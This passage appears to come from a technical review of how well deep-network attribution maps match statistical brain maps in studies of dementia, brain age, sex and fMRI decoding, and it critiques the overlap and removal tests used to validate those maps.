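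They used the same LRP rules to make three control maps that should have had little to do with dementia: one from the dementia network given scrambled scans, one from a network with random weights, and one from a network trained to tell men from women. They compared each map with the reference using normalised cross-correlation, a similarity score that reaches 1 for identical patterns. The dementia map scored 0.64, and the three controls scored 0.41, 0.40 and 0.12.

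Training the network to recognise dementia clearly improved the match. But two of the controls scored about 0.4 without that training, so 0.64 is much less impressive than it would be against a baseline of zero. The sex classifier is an especially demanding control because it was a working network that had learned to use real anatomical features. Similar controls would help to interpret the Dice of 0.55.

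Leonardsen and colleagues also computed Dice across a range of thresholds, not just the best value. As the threshold rose and the maps shrank to their strongest voxels, the overlap fell steadily for all three controls but levelled off for the dementia map. The dementia network's strongest relevance was therefore more likely to overlap the reference map than the controls' was.

The regions matched fairly well too. The nucleus accumbens, the amygdala and the parahippocampal gyrus were the most important regions in both the relevance map and the reference. Yet the hippocampus did not stand out in the relevance map, which surprised Leonardsen and colleagues. They think this is mainly because the network's filters cover an area larger than the hippocampus, and LRP spreads relevance back over that whole area. They also suspect that the network detects shrinkage from the gaps left around a region,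 which fits the rings that Dyrba and colleagues found. If so, a network could detect hippocampal shrinkage correctly while its relevance fell on the fluid next to the hippocampus, and a voxel-by-voxel comparison would show this as a disagreement.

The averaged map describes only the patients the network classified correctly. In patients it had misclassified as healthy, the relevance maps were indistinguishable from those of healthy people. Good agreement between the averaged map and the reference therefore does not show how many patients the network misses, or why.

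Leonardsen and colleagues checked faithfulness separately by gradually hiding the most relevant parts of each patient's scan. The dementia score fell much faster than when they hid the regions highlighted by the control maps. They acknowledge that this test is somewhat circular, because a map made from a network should find the places that affect that network. Still, the map that best matched the literature also identified regions the prediction depended on.

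### Six attribution methods and VBM on autopsy cases

Chattopadhyay and colleagues made a closer comparison than a meta-analysis allows, since a meta-analysis draws on different people, scanners and software. Their scans came from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center (NACC), which combines records from more than 40 American research centres. They used 950 people for the networks and up to 513 of them for VBM. For each of six kinds of pathology, they trained a network on the scans alone, with labels confirmed at autopsy. They then produced attribution maps with occlusion, Guided Grad-CAM, SHAP, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and LRP, and averaged them over the test scans.

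SmoothGrad and LRP gave the clearest match, for tau in the temporal lobes. The six methods generally did not agree well on which regions mattered.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues judged the agreement by eye. They call the overlap "considerable" in their results but "partial" in their discussion, where they also caution that the comparison is qualitative and does not validate the model. The published figures show the middle slice of the brain in each direction. The middle slice that runs from front to back passes through the brain stem and misses both temporal lobes, so what stands out depends partly on the choice of slice.

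Using six methods also gives more chances of a match. If an unrelated map had a one-in-five chance of showing a strong signal in the temporal lobes, and the six maps were independent, two or more of them would show one about 34% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because the real maps come from the same network and are not independent. Still, two matches out of six is not strong evidence without a measure of how well each map fits.

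Some disagreement between the methods was predictable from their settings. The occlusion cube was only 6 mm wide, while Dyrba and colleagues used a 30 mm cube with 125 times the volume. Hiding 6 mm of a hippocampus leaves most of it visible, so the network's output may hardly change. SmoothGrad hides nothing, so it can still highlight the same region strongly.

### One-sided maps and the brain stem

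All the maps for Lewy bodies were lopsided, as were the SmoothGrad maps for every pathology. Redundancy between the two hemispheres could explain why a particular network relies on one of them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues add that occlusion hides a structure on one side but leaves its counterpart visible, so the method may pick out asymmetric features. Brains become more asymmetric with age, and more so with dementia.

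This doesn't explain why SmoothGrad was lopsided for all six pathologies. One possible cause is that Chattopadhyay and colleagues used the same random seed in every experiment, so networks with the same design may have started from identical weights and kept the same initial bias toward one side. If the test scans were flipped from left to right and the bright area stayed on the same side of the image, the cause would be the network or the attribution method rather than the patients' anatomy. Böhle and colleagues and Dyrba and colleagues added mirrored scans during training, which makes a network less likely to treat the sides differently.

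The VBM analysis had little chance of showing an effect in the brain stem, even if one existed, because it tested grey matter and the brain stem is mostly white matter. The statistical map is therefore weak evidence against the attribution signal there. Chattopadhyay and colleagues suggest that this signal may come from the attribution methods, leftover alignment errors, or something that merely correlates with the pathology.

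They mention one candidate for the last of these, the strong link between brain stem shrinkage and mortality. In their models without scans, the time between the scan and death was among the most influential predictors of pathology. A network might therefore predict pathology better by using the brain stem to estimate how close a person was to death. This is speculative, but it would produce the mismatch, because the VBM model adjusted for the time between scan and death and the network did not.

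Alignment may also have affected the comparison. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe the registration of the network's scans as nonlinear but with six degrees of freedom, which normally allows only shifts and rotations. If the scans were only shifted and rotated, brains of different sizes would not have lined up. This would have blurred the average attribution map but not the VBM map, which used a separate nonlinear alignment.

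### When prediction and VBM disagree

The networks' accuracy makes the comparison stranger. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive cases and its accuracy on negative cases, so guessing gives 0.50. The last column covers a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. It received no scan, only age, sex, clinical diagnosis and the time between scan and death.

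| Pathology | People in VBM (positive) | Significant VBM result | Network given only the scan | Random forest without the scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amyloid | 513 (439) | Yes | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Tau | 501 (350) | Yes | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Amyloid in blood vessels | 512 (336) | Yes | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TDP-43 | 241 (76) | No | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Lewy bodies | 512 (206) | No | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Hippocampal sclerosis | No result given | No result given | 0.56 | 0.66 |

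The network was most accurate for TDP-43, for which VBM found no significant association. Its accuracy was close to chance for cerebral amyloid angiopathy (amyloid in the blood vessels), for which VBM did find one. In these two cases, stronger anatomical effects did not make a condition easier to predict.

The small VBM sample can't fully account for the TDP-43 result. If a single voxel were enough to classify people with a balanced accuracy of 0.79, positive and negative cases would have to differ there by about 1.6 standard deviations. With 76 positive and 165 negative cases, an unadjusted test would give a t-value of around 12, which would survive any correction for multiple comparisons. The network could instead have combined many weak signals. Twenty independent regions that each differed by 0.36 standard deviations would together allow the same accuracy, but each would have an expected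 t-value of only 2.6 and could easily be non-significant after correction.

A simpler explanation is that the network reached 0.79 largely by detecting the brain shrinkage that comes with age and dementia. The random forest reached 0.77 without any scan, using only age, diagnosis and time to death. The VBM model included age and diagnosis as covariates, which removed these differences. If this is right, both results are correct, and the network's map mostly shows ageing and dementia rather than anything specific to TDP-43.

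Chance could have contributed as well. The test set had only about 100 people, and many participants had no TDP-43 result. If about half of the test group had one, the 95% margin on 0.79 would be roughly ±0.13. The exact figure would then be unreliable, though probably still better than guessing.

To separate these explanations, researchers could repeat the VBM analysis without age and diagnosis and see whether a TDP-43 effect appears where the network's map is bright. They could also test the network among people of similar age with the same diagnosis. If its accuracy dropped to 0.5, that would mean it had learned little about TDP-43 itself.

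The same concern applies to the match for tau. The network scored 0.64, slightly below the 0.66 that the random forest achieved without a scan. A network that recognised only dementia would also highlight the temporal lobes, because Alzheimer's disease causes much of its damage there. The VBM map shows an association with tau among people with the same diagnosis, so the two maps could highlight the temporal lobes for different reasons. For amyloid, the network did clearly better than the random forest (0.72 against 0.58), so it is more likely to have learned something specific from the scan.

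A significant VBM result for amyloid in the blood vessels is compatible with weak prediction, because in a sample of this size a voxel with a t-value of 4 would classify people with a balanced accuracy of only about 0.57. The association may also be partly due to other pathologies that tend to occur with this one, since the VBM covariates did not include them. Amyloid in the blood vessels and amyloid elsewhere in the brain were both associated with shrinkage in the posterior cingulate cortex.

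Genes seem to matter more than the scan here. Adding APOE gene variants raised the random forest's score from 0.65 to 0.78. A hybrid network that combined the scan with genetic and clinical information reached 0.76, so the scan did not noticeably help. Chattopadhyay and colleagues made no attribution maps for the hybrid network because they could not cleanly separate the image's influence from that of the other data.

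Scanner differences could also have influenced the networks, which, unlike the VBM model, did not adjust for them. Chattopadhyay and colleagues argue that training on data from over 40 centres makes it unlikely that the appearance of any one scanner's images correlated with a pathology. But several centres could still differ in both their scanners and the kinds of patients they recruit. The researchers write in one place that they did not rigorously test the networks on held-out sites, and in another that they did a held-out test within NACC and found broadly consistent performance.

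Networks that perform near chance cast the most doubt on using agreement with VBM as evidence that a map is valid. Chattopadhyay and colleagues cite overlap with VBM as support for the biological validity of their maps for amyloid, tau and amyloid in the blood vessels. But the network scored only 0.53 (about ±0.10) for amyloid in the blood vessels. If its map does overlap with VBM, a network can produce a matching map even when it can barely detect the condition.

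Hippocampal sclerosis is a similar case. It involves severe loss of neurons in the hippocampus, and the attribution maps emphasised the hippocampus, along with other regions. Chattopadhyay and colleagues regard this as sensible, but the match is unconvincing because the network could barely recognise the condition, with a balanced accuracy of 0.56 and an F1 score of 0.19. F1 is the Dice formula applied to people instead of voxels, so the people the network labelled as having hippocampal sclerosis overlapped very little with those who had it. The network may have responded to any hippocampal shrinkage, which is also common in Alzheimer's disease and so doesn't distinguish the two conditions.

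Balanced accuracy can understate what a network has learned, because it depends on the cut-off between positive and negative. A network could rank people fairly well by risk and still score close to 0.5 if the cut-off were badly placed, which is especially likely when positive cases are rare. The ROC area would show whether that happened here.

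## Brain age: relevance compared with measured anatomy

Early Alzheimer's disease damages some parts of the brain much more than others, so an attribution map can clearly highlight the wrong regions. A map for age can hardly do so, because almost every region changes with age. Levakov, Rosenthal and colleagues (2020), in *From a deep learning model back to the brain*, found that volume correlated significantly with age in more than 93% of the regions they measured. A network can predict a person's age from a scan (their "brain age") using only a fraction of these changes.

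Overlap scores are of little use when the statistical map covers most of the brain. If it marks 90% of the brain and an attribution map marks 5%, even a random attribution map has a precision of about 0.90, and one that lies entirely within the statistical map cannot exceed a Dice score of 0.11. Two more useful questions are which of the many ageing regions a network uses, and whether a region's relevance varies with its anatomy from person to person.

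### Maps dominated by fluid

Levakov and colleagues collected 10,176 scans of people aged 4 to 94 and trained ten networks on 90% of them. On the test scans, the networks' combined prediction was off by 3.1 years on average. The researchers averaged SmoothGrad maps from 100 people for each network, then took the median across networks. The strongest attributions were in the ventricles and cisterns, the fluid-filled spaces inside and around the brain. This makes sense because fluid fills the space left by shrinking tissue, so its volume reflects tissue loss in many places. Fluid also contrasts sharply with tissue, which may make it easy for a network to use.

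They compared this map with an ALE map of VBM studies of ageing. The average ALE value in the relevance map's top 1% of voxels was higher than in any of 10,000 random selections of voxels. This test is too easy, because an arbitrary smooth map could also pass it. The random voxels were scattered, while most of the top voxels formed just 20 clusters. Both maps highlighted subcortical areas, the insula and the areas around the lateral and third ventricles, but only the ALE map highlighted other cortical regions.

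Cortical regions missing from the attribution map may still carry information about age. The ten networks had the same design and training scans and differed only in their random starting weights. Yet when Levakov and colleagues compared the top 5% of voxels between networks, the average Dice was only 0.17, against 0.05 expected by chance. Maps of the same network from two separate groups of about 100 people were much more alike, with a Dice of 0.74. Since so many regions carry information about age, each network probably uses a different selection.

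Levakov and colleagues also checked the result without using attribution maps. In 619 people, they adjusted regional volumes for age and correlated them with the error in predicted age. The correlations were strongest for the ventricles and other fluid spaces, which supports the map. The fourth ventricle was the exception, even though it was part of the cluster with the highest attribution.

*Bias and generalizability of brain age prediction models* (2026) applied LRP to two newer networks and again found the highest relevance in the lateral ventricles, although LRP may highlight ventricles whether or not a network relies on them. In *Brain Structural Saliency Over The Ages*, Taylor, Shock and colleagues (2022) applied both LRP and DeepLift to the same network and got different maps. LRP highlighted the ventricles, while DeepLift mostly highlighted the tissue around them. Both maps could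 reflect the same tissue shrinkage, but only the DeepLift map would overlap well with a VBM map of grey matter.

Guo and colleagues tried seven attribution methods on their brain-age network. Four highlighted the ventricles, hippocampal regions and cortical surface. The other three (plain gradients, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM) highlighted only voxels outside the brain.

The network's input also matters. In *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained networks on grey-matter maps, which leave out the cerebrospinal fluid. For age, the highest attributions were in the insula, putamen, thalamus, pallidum and caudate nucleus. Some of these structures border the ventricles, and Abrol and colleagues speculate that ventricular enlargement may explain their high attributions.

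A ranking of regions can also be more precise than the map it is based on. In *Deep transfer learning of structural magnetic resonance imaging fused with blood parameters* (2021), the amygdala had the highest Grad-CAM score for age (1.00), followed by the pallidum (0.99). These small structures are close together, and Grad-CAM is probably too coarse to separate them.

### Relevance and anatomy in 1,855 people

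Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, tested whether relevance varies with anatomy from person to person, using scans of adults aged 18 to 82 from a population study in Leipzig. One ensemble of ten networks used T1-weighted scans, and another used FLAIR scans, in which fluid is dark and damaged white matter is bright. The ensembles' age predictions were wrong by an average of 4.3 and 4.1 years, respectively.

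The researchers made LRP maps only for people whose scans were not in the training data. They had fixed the constant term in each network's output at the sample's mean age, so positive relevance is evidence that a person is older than average and negative relevance is evidence that they are younger.

For most measurements, they summed the relevance in each region of a person's brain, then correlated these sums with the person's anatomy. They expected more relevance where tissue was thinner or smaller. They also examined fractional anisotropy, which measures how strongly water diffuses in one direction and tends to fall when white-matter fibres deteriorate.

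| Measurement | Significant regions | Mean r | Strongest r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical thickness | 42 of 68 | −0.20 | −0.44, right inferior parietal cortex |
| Cortical volume | 44 of 68 | −0.22 | −0.40, left inferior temporal gyrus |
| Subcortical, cerebellar and brain stem volume | 19 | −0.28 | −0.52, left cerebellar grey matter |
| Volume of ventricles and other fluid spaces | 5 | 0.44 | 0.69, right lateral ventricle |
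| Fractional anisotropy, FLAIR relevance | 23 of 48 | −0.13 | −0.25, left superior fronto-occipital fasciculus |
| Fractional anisotropy, T1 relevance | 29 of 48 | −0.15 | −0.31, right tapetum |

The table leaves out a few regions with weak correlations in the opposite direction, including one for cortical thickness and four for cortical volume. Hofmann and colleagues suspect these reflect errors in tracing the outer surface of the cortex.

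The relationships are widespread, but most are weak. With 1,855 people, a correlation of only about 0.08 is significant after strict correction for 68 tests. At a correlation of −0.20, thickness and relevance share 4% of their variance.

### What age and region size contribute

Age alone could produce much of this pattern. Under LRP's conservation rule, the relevance in person $i$'s map should add up to roughly $f(x_i)-m$, where $f(x_i)$ is the predicted age and $m$ is the sample's mean age. Suppose every person's map gives region $r$ the same share $k$ of that total:

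$$R_r^{(i)} = k\,\bigl(f(x_i)-m\bigr)$$

The correlation between the region's relevance and its volume then equals the correlation between predicted age and volume for any positive $k$, however small. Predicted age closely follows actual age, so relevance would correlate negatively with volume in a region that shrinks with age and positively in one that expands, even if it contained no information about the region's anatomy beyond the person's age.

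Hofmann and colleagues used ordinary correlations without adjusting for age. If relevance and anatomy are linked only through age, and the relationships are linear, then

$$r_{\text{relevance, anatomy}} = r_{\text{relevance, age}} \times r_{\text{anatomy, age}}$$

A correlation of −0.20 would arise, for example, if age correlated at 0.5 with relevance and at −0.4 with thickness. The ventricle result is harder to explain this way, because ventricular volume would have to correlate with age at 0.69 or more.

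Region size also complicates the comparison. Suppose two older people both have an average relevance of 0.0002 years per voxel in a ventricle, but one ventricle has 20,000 voxels and the other 40,000. The sums are 4 and 8 years, so summed relevance rises with volume even though the average per voxel is the same. For shrinking tissue, the same effect counteracts the negative correlations that Hofmann and colleagues found. Both effects reverse in people younger than average if their relevance is negative.

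Hofmann and colleagues chose sums because averages have their own bias. If two people have the same predicted age, the larger brain has the same total relevance spread over more voxels, so its average is lower. Reporting both sums and averages would show which results depend on this choice.

Fluid usually has an intensity of zero on these T1-weighted scans, and Hofmann and colleagues note that such voxels receive no relevance, so the relevance counted inside a ventricle may come mostly from its edges. A larger ventricle usually has more edge, which could also strengthen the correlation of 0.69. Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge that untrained networks often highlight strong contrasts. They averaged across people to reduce noise, but this would not remove an edge that appears in everyone. Running the same analysis on an untrained network would show how much of the correlation arises without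 learning.

These correlations also measure agreement across people, not across space, so the table does not rank regions by how much the networks used them.

### The cerebellum and perivascular spaces

Cerebellar grey matter had the strongest correlation of any tissue, although earlier research had found that its volume was less strongly linked to age than that of the hippocampus or nucleus accumbens. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that FreeSurfer, the software they used to measure volume, may work poorly in the cerebellum because it was designed for the cerebral cortex. The networks use image intensity directly and might detect ageing that the software misses. But the correlation of −0.52 also relied on FreeSurfer volumes, and random measurement errors should have weakened it. Their other suggestion, that researchers have underestimated ageing in the cerebellum, fits the result better.

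The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (2026) describes the cerebellum as "incorrectly attributed". This is an overstatement, because a strong correlation does not show that the networks gave the cerebellum too much relevance. An age-adjusted analysis, or a test of how much accuracy drops without the cerebellum, would be more informative.

By contrast, the total volume of the fluid-filled perivascular spaces around small blood vessels correlated with age at 0.40, but the networks did not consistently give these spaces more relevance than other tissue. On T1-weighted scans, their average relevance was no higher than the brain's average. Hofmann and colleagues widened the marked areas by one and two voxels to include the borders, in case the fluid's zero intensity was hiding an effect, but this made no difference.

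On FLAIR scans, relevance in the perivascular spaces was higher than the brain's average, but not higher than the average among voxels with positive relevance. There was no excess around the basal ganglia, where the spaces are larger and easier to detect. Hofmann and colleagues think the overall increase may have come from nearby cortex or from white-matter lesions that form around the spaces.

Those lesions appear as bright patches on FLAIR scans and are another common sign of small-vessel disease. They had passed the stricter test in the group's earlier study, where their average relevance exceeded the average positive relevance elsewhere, although they accounted for only a fraction of the total. Since lesions and perivascular spaces often occur together, the spaces may have given the networks little information beyond what the lesions provided. Hofmann and colleagues also suggest that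 the spaces may be too subtle compared with other signs of ageing.

The contrast with cortical thickness is hard to interpret because the researchers used different tests. For perivascular spaces, they compared relevance inside and outside the spaces within each person. For the cortex, they correlated relevance with thickness across people. Many of the cortical regions might have failed the within-person test, and the perivascular spaces might have passed the across-person test.

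### Using the maps to choose what to measure

Ahmadi, Armstrong and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based MRI analysis reveals Lewy body co-pathology accelerates brain aging*, used attribution maps only as a first step. They trained a brain-age network on people without cognitive impairment and applied it to 803 people with impairment, grouped by spinal-fluid tests for Alzheimer's disease and Lewy bodies. People who tested positive for both had the largest gap between predicted and actual age, and their gap grew fastest. The researchers used differences between the groups' average gradient maps, along with earlier research, to choose regions for separate volume measurements.

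They call the maps "hypothesis-generating" and do not treat them as direct evidence of tissue loss. In the separate measurements, the chosen regions did shrink faster when Lewy bodies accompanied Alzheimer's disease.

This confirms that those regions shrink, but not that the maps were a good basis for selecting them. All ten regional volumes in the researchers' baseline comparison differed between the four groups. The basal ganglia, which the researchers chose partly from the maps, differed least. They differed less than the fusiform gyrus and insula, which the researchers left for a supplementary analysis. A better test would compare shrinkage in the highlighted regions with shrinkage in similarly sized regions that the maps did not highlight.

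Maurer, Kozarzewski and colleagues (2025), in *Metabolic inflammation, brain age and cognitive functioning*, drew a more direct conclusion from attribution results in weight-loss trials. They described "widespread brain age-related tissue alterations" and also linked brain age to performance on a cognitive test. A separate VBM analysis or regional measurements would give stronger evidence that the tissue itself had changed.

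### Sex maps and comparisons in the same people

Sex could be an easier test than age because VBM differences between men and women are less widespread, but head size is an obvious shortcut for a model. *Classifying sex with volume-matched brain MRI* (2023) showed that head size isn't the only usable difference. It matched men and women for head size and still classified 92% of people correctly from grey matter, and 85% in another cohort.

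In *Deep learning identifies morphological determinants of sex differences in the pre-adolescent brain*, Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2020) accounted for head size, age, puberty and socioeconomic status in 8,144 children aged 9 and 10. Their network's pattern included parts of the cerebellum, the amygdala, hippocampus, insula and putamen. In *Novel findings from 2,838 Adult Brains on Sex Differences in Gray Matter*, Lotze, Domin and colleagues (2019) used voxel-wise tests in adults. They found more grey matter in women in several areas, including prefrontal cortex and the posterior insula, and more in men in subcortical temporal areas. The two patterns partly overlap, but the studies covered different age groups.

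Abrol and colleagues' network classified sex correctly in 98% of adults, with the highest attribution in the left inferior parietal lobe. They cite earlier anatomical studies that support many of the highlighted regions, but these regions include parts of the frontal, parietal and occipital lobes, deep structures and the cerebellum, so some matches were almost inevitable. Two attribution methods gave very similar regional relevance scores in a combined age-and-sex task (r = 0.92), but this correlation does not measure agreement with a statistical map.

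Making both maps from the same people would remove differences in age range, scanner and sample. The medical AI company Owkin (2018) produced the kinds of map needed for this comparison for age, including voxel-wise correlations, linear-model weights and occlusion maps from convolutional networks. But no one seems to have published an overlap score between a deep network's age or sex map and a VBM map of the same people.

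The nearest comparison for sex uses simpler classifiers. Zhou and colleagues, whose VBM results changed so much with the processing software, also trained a sex classifier on each pipeline's output, using 100 people for training and 100 for testing. Accuracy ranged from 68% to 94%, and clusters of predictive voxels overlapped across pipelines only in the parahippocampal cortex. Because both reference and prediction maps are this sensitive to processing, a single overlap score for sex would mean little unless researchers repeated the comparison across pipelines.

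## Brain activity: maps that match the statistics can be less faithful to the model

Functional MRI (fMRI) takes a series of scans while a person performs a task. Active neurons draw in oxygen-rich blood, which slightly changes the signal, so each voxel gives an indirect measure of local activity. The phenotype here is a mental state, such as looking at a face. The statistical map comes from the same general linear model, with activity replacing grey matter as the outcome. To make an attribution map, researchers train a network to recognise the state from the activity, which they call decoding. Each person goes through all the states in a task, so age and head size can't explain the differences between states.

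Thomas, Ré and Poldrack (2023), in *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, made attribution maps and statistical maps from the same datasets. They also tested how well each attribution method identified the voxels that the networks needed. The methods whose maps agreed best with the statistical maps did worst on this test.

### Nine methods on three decoding tasks

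In the first dataset, 58 people either felt heat on the forearm or looked at photographs of a former partner or a friend, and the network's task was to distinguish heat from social rejection. The other two datasets had 44 people each and came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain scans. In one, people moved the left or right hand, the left or right foot, or the tongue, which gave five states. In the other, a working-memory task, they looked at pictures of bodies, faces, places or tools.

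The networks received one activity map per trial. Thomas and colleagues kept a fifth of the people for testing and trained ten networks per dataset, changing the random seed and the split between training and validation data each time. In their 2022 preprint, they reported mean test accuracies of 89%, 96% and 85%, compared with 50%, 20% and 25% for guessing. For the journal version, they searched again for the best network design, and working-memory accuracy fell to 78% while the others barely changed.

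They applied nine attribution methods to the test trials and put the results through the same two-stage group analysis as the activity data. Each final map, whether of activity or attribution, compares one state with all the others. They used mutual information to measure the similarity between maps, and correlation gave the same pattern. The journal version adds a second reference map from NeuroQuery, a tool that uses 13,459 publications to predict where activity should appear for a phrase such as "face perception".

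Four of the methods measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The other five, called contribution methods below, divide the output, or its difference from a baseline, among the parts of the input. Thomas and colleagues class input times gradient as a sensitivity method, but it behaved like the contribution methods. A "yes" in the table means the method did comparatively well.

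| Method | Type | Agrees with the reference maps | Finds voxels the network needs | Changes with shuffled labels or random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Sensitivity | Yes | No | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Sensitivity | Yes | No | No |
| DeepLift SHAP | Contribution | No | Yes | Yes |
| DeepLift, Integrated Gradients, LRP, input times gradient | Contribution | No | Yes | No |

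In the maps for faces, nearly all the methods highlighted the fusiform face area, which responds strongly to faces, though DeepLift SHAP marked only a small part of it. The statistical map also included parts of the superior temporal gyrus, the supramarginal gyrus and the precuneus. Gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation highlighted these too, but the contribution methods mostly left them out.

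Thomas and colleagues describe a "gradient" between faithfulness and agreement with other evidence, but the methods might be better described as two clusters. LRP, DeepLift and input times gradient give the same map in some networks, so the five contribution methods do not provide five independent confirmations.

The last column of the table is surprising because guided backpropagation had failed an earlier test of this kind on photographs. The contribution methods may have changed less because they use the input values, which stay the same when the network's weights change. Thomas and colleagues compared the random networks' maps only with the trained networks' maps, so they did not measure how much agreement with the statistical map would arise without learning.

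### What the removal test measures

To test faithfulness, Thomas and colleagues ranked the voxels by attribution, set the highest-ranked ones to zero and ran the network again. They increased the share of zeroed voxels from 0% to 50% and recorded the share at which accuracy first fell to chance. If a map correctly identifies the voxels the network relies on, accuracy should fall to chance with fewer voxels zeroed.

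This test favours contribution methods almost by construction. In a linear network, setting voxel $v$ to zero lowers the score by

$$f(x) - f(x_{v\to 0}) = w_v x_v$$

which is exactly input times gradient. A gradient map ranks voxels by the size of $w_v$ alone. Take a network that recognises a face when its score is above zero:

| Voxel | Weight | Activity | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
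| A | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

The score is 1.3. Input times gradient ranks B first, and removing B lowers the score to −0.7, so the network gets the answer wrong. The gradient ranks A first and C second, but removing both raises the score to 2, making the network more confident in the correct answer. The gradient map is still correct that the score responds most steeply to A. It fails the test because the test removes all of a voxel's activity, while a gradient describes the effect of a small change.

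Ignoring signs also seems to make maps less faithful in practice. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran removal tests on a network that classified breast MRI scans. They measured the network's average confidence as they removed more and more of the image, so a lower score means a more faithful map. Grad-CAM scored 0.336, against 0.512 for removing patches at random. When they averaged its maps over all possible diagnoses and used absolute gradients, its score rose to 0.475, not much better than random. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from ignoring signs.

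Setting voxels to zero might also make the network fail because the input is unnatural rather than because it lacks information. Zero is less strange in an activity map than in an anatomical scan, but a real brain would never have exactly zero activity in just the voxels that matter most to the network. Thomas and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes fell below chance, and they suggest that the altered maps consistently looked like a different state. If so, accuracy falling to chance doesn't show that all the useful information is gone.

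This effect can be large in electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Širca, Alimardani and colleagues (2026) tested foundation models, networks pre-trained on many unlabelled recordings and then adapted to particular tasks. They dropped each electrode's signal with a probability of one half. When they replaced the missing signals with zeros, a model called BrainOmni lost 12.8 percentage points of accuracy. When they left those electrodes out of the input instead, it lost only 2.4 points, so about four-fifths of the original loss came from the zeros.

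The choice of replacement can also hide differences between attribution methods. When Poolpol and colleagues replaced patches with an extreme dark value, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and random removal scored 0.355, so the Grad-CAM map looked almost useless. The much larger gap given above came from making the network ignore the patches completely. They conclude that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, although the top two methods were the same each time and only their order changed.

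An ordinary three-dimensional convolutional network can't ignore individual voxels in this way, so Thomas and colleagues needed a replacement value. Activity from another trial would have been more realistic than zero. If the contribution methods still performed better with that replacement, the evidence that they are more faithful would be stronger.

### Why the linear prediction failed

Thomas and colleagues explain the conflict by redundancy. When several voxels carry the same information, a network may use only some of them, and a faithful map should leave out the rest.

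Redundancy explains why a faithful map can be incomplete, but not why gradient maps were more complete. If a network doesn't use a voxel, changing that voxel doesn't change the output, so its gradient is also zero. Thomas and colleagues suggest that sensitivity methods pick up a broader set of voxels that the network uses. This could happen in a nonlinear network if a voxel contributes little in a particular trial but would affect the output if its activity changed.

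The linear case predicts the opposite result, because averaged Integrated Gradients and DeepLift maps with an average baseline equal the weight times the group difference, while gradient maps contain only the weight.

The mismatch may be partly due to how Thomas and colleagues combined the maps. They always explained the score for the correct state, then compared attributions between states. Consider a voxel whose activity averages 3 during heat, 1 during rejection and 2 overall, and a linear network that weights it +1 for heat and −1 for rejection.

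| Map | Heat trials | Rejection trials | Heat minus rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Contribution, average baseline | 1 × (3 − 2) = 1 | −1 × (1 − 2) = 1 | 0 |
| Contribution, zero baseline | 1 × 3 = 3 | −1 × 1 = −1 | 4 |
| Gradient, with its sign | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Gradient, absolute value | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the average baseline, the voxel helps the network equally in both states, so it disappears from the final map. With the zero baseline, it stays in the map, but its value depends on total activity rather than on the difference between the states. If the activities were 11 and 9, the difference would still be 2, but the contribution would rise from 4 to 20. The signed gradient gives the right direction in both cases.

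This might help explain why guided backpropagation, which does not take absolute values, agreed best with the statistical maps, but it can't be the full explanation. Thomas and colleagues used absolute values for plain gradients and SmoothGrad. Those values would cancel in this example, yet both methods still agreed fairly well with the statistical maps. The cancellation is also much weaker with four or five states, and the same split appeared in datasets with that many.

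The choice of baseline doesn't fully explain the poor agreement either. Half of each Integrated Gradients map came from a zero baseline, which weakens the link with group differences. But DeepLift SHAP also agreed poorly, even though it used only real activity maps as baselines, which should come close to the average-baseline case. Applying all nine methods to a linear classifier trained on the same data would help identify the cause, because any disagreement with the formula could then come only from the group analysis or the similarity measure.

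### Choosing a method by its overlap

Thomas and colleagues recommend DeepLift SHAP to researchers who want to understand the network's decisions, or DeepLift or Integrated Gradients if DeepLift SHAP is impractical. They recommend sensitivity methods to those who only want to use the network to study the brain, and particularly guided backpropagation if the network is built with ReLUs.

The first recommendation is reasonable, subject to the problems with the removal test. The second is less convincing, because a researcher who wants to know which voxels are associated with a mental state can get that directly from the general linear model. A network is useful mainly if it finds something the statistical map misses, such as a combination of regions, and choosing the attribution method that best reproduces the statistical map could hide such a finding. Thomas and colleagues advise considering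 simpler models for studies with few mental states and up to about a hundred people.

Overlap with a statistical map therefore isn't enough to rank attribution methods. A program that ignored the network and returned the statistical map would get a perfect score. Lower overlap can also come from the network rather than the attribution method. Munroe and colleagues describe an earlier study in which LRP maps matched a meta-analysis well for bodies and faces but less well for places and tools. LRP may have done worse on places and tools, or the network may have recognised them from only some of the relevant regions. The removal test isn't enough by itself either, since SmoothGrad did poorly on it here but accurately located known effects in structural scans.

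Researchers still use overlap as evidence that a network has learned real biology. In *SLIM-Brain*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a foundation model on fMRI scans and adapted it to identify attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), with 63.5% accuracy. They report that its Integrated Gradients map "substantially" overlaps with an ADHD map from Neurosynth, an automated meta-analysis tool, but give no overlap score. According to their appendix, they used the Neurosynth map itself as the network's input, with a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives zero to every voxel where the input equals the baseline, so the result could only highlight voxels that were non-zero in the Neurosynth map.

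Širca and colleagues draw a more careful conclusion from the five EEG foundation models they mapped. Attributions often fell on the expected parts of the scalp, such as the electrodes over the movement areas during motor tasks. They call this necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model is trustworthy. It may not even be necessary, since a model could use a real signal that earlier studies missed. Some of their maps for imagined movement also showed frontal relevance, which could come from eye movements.

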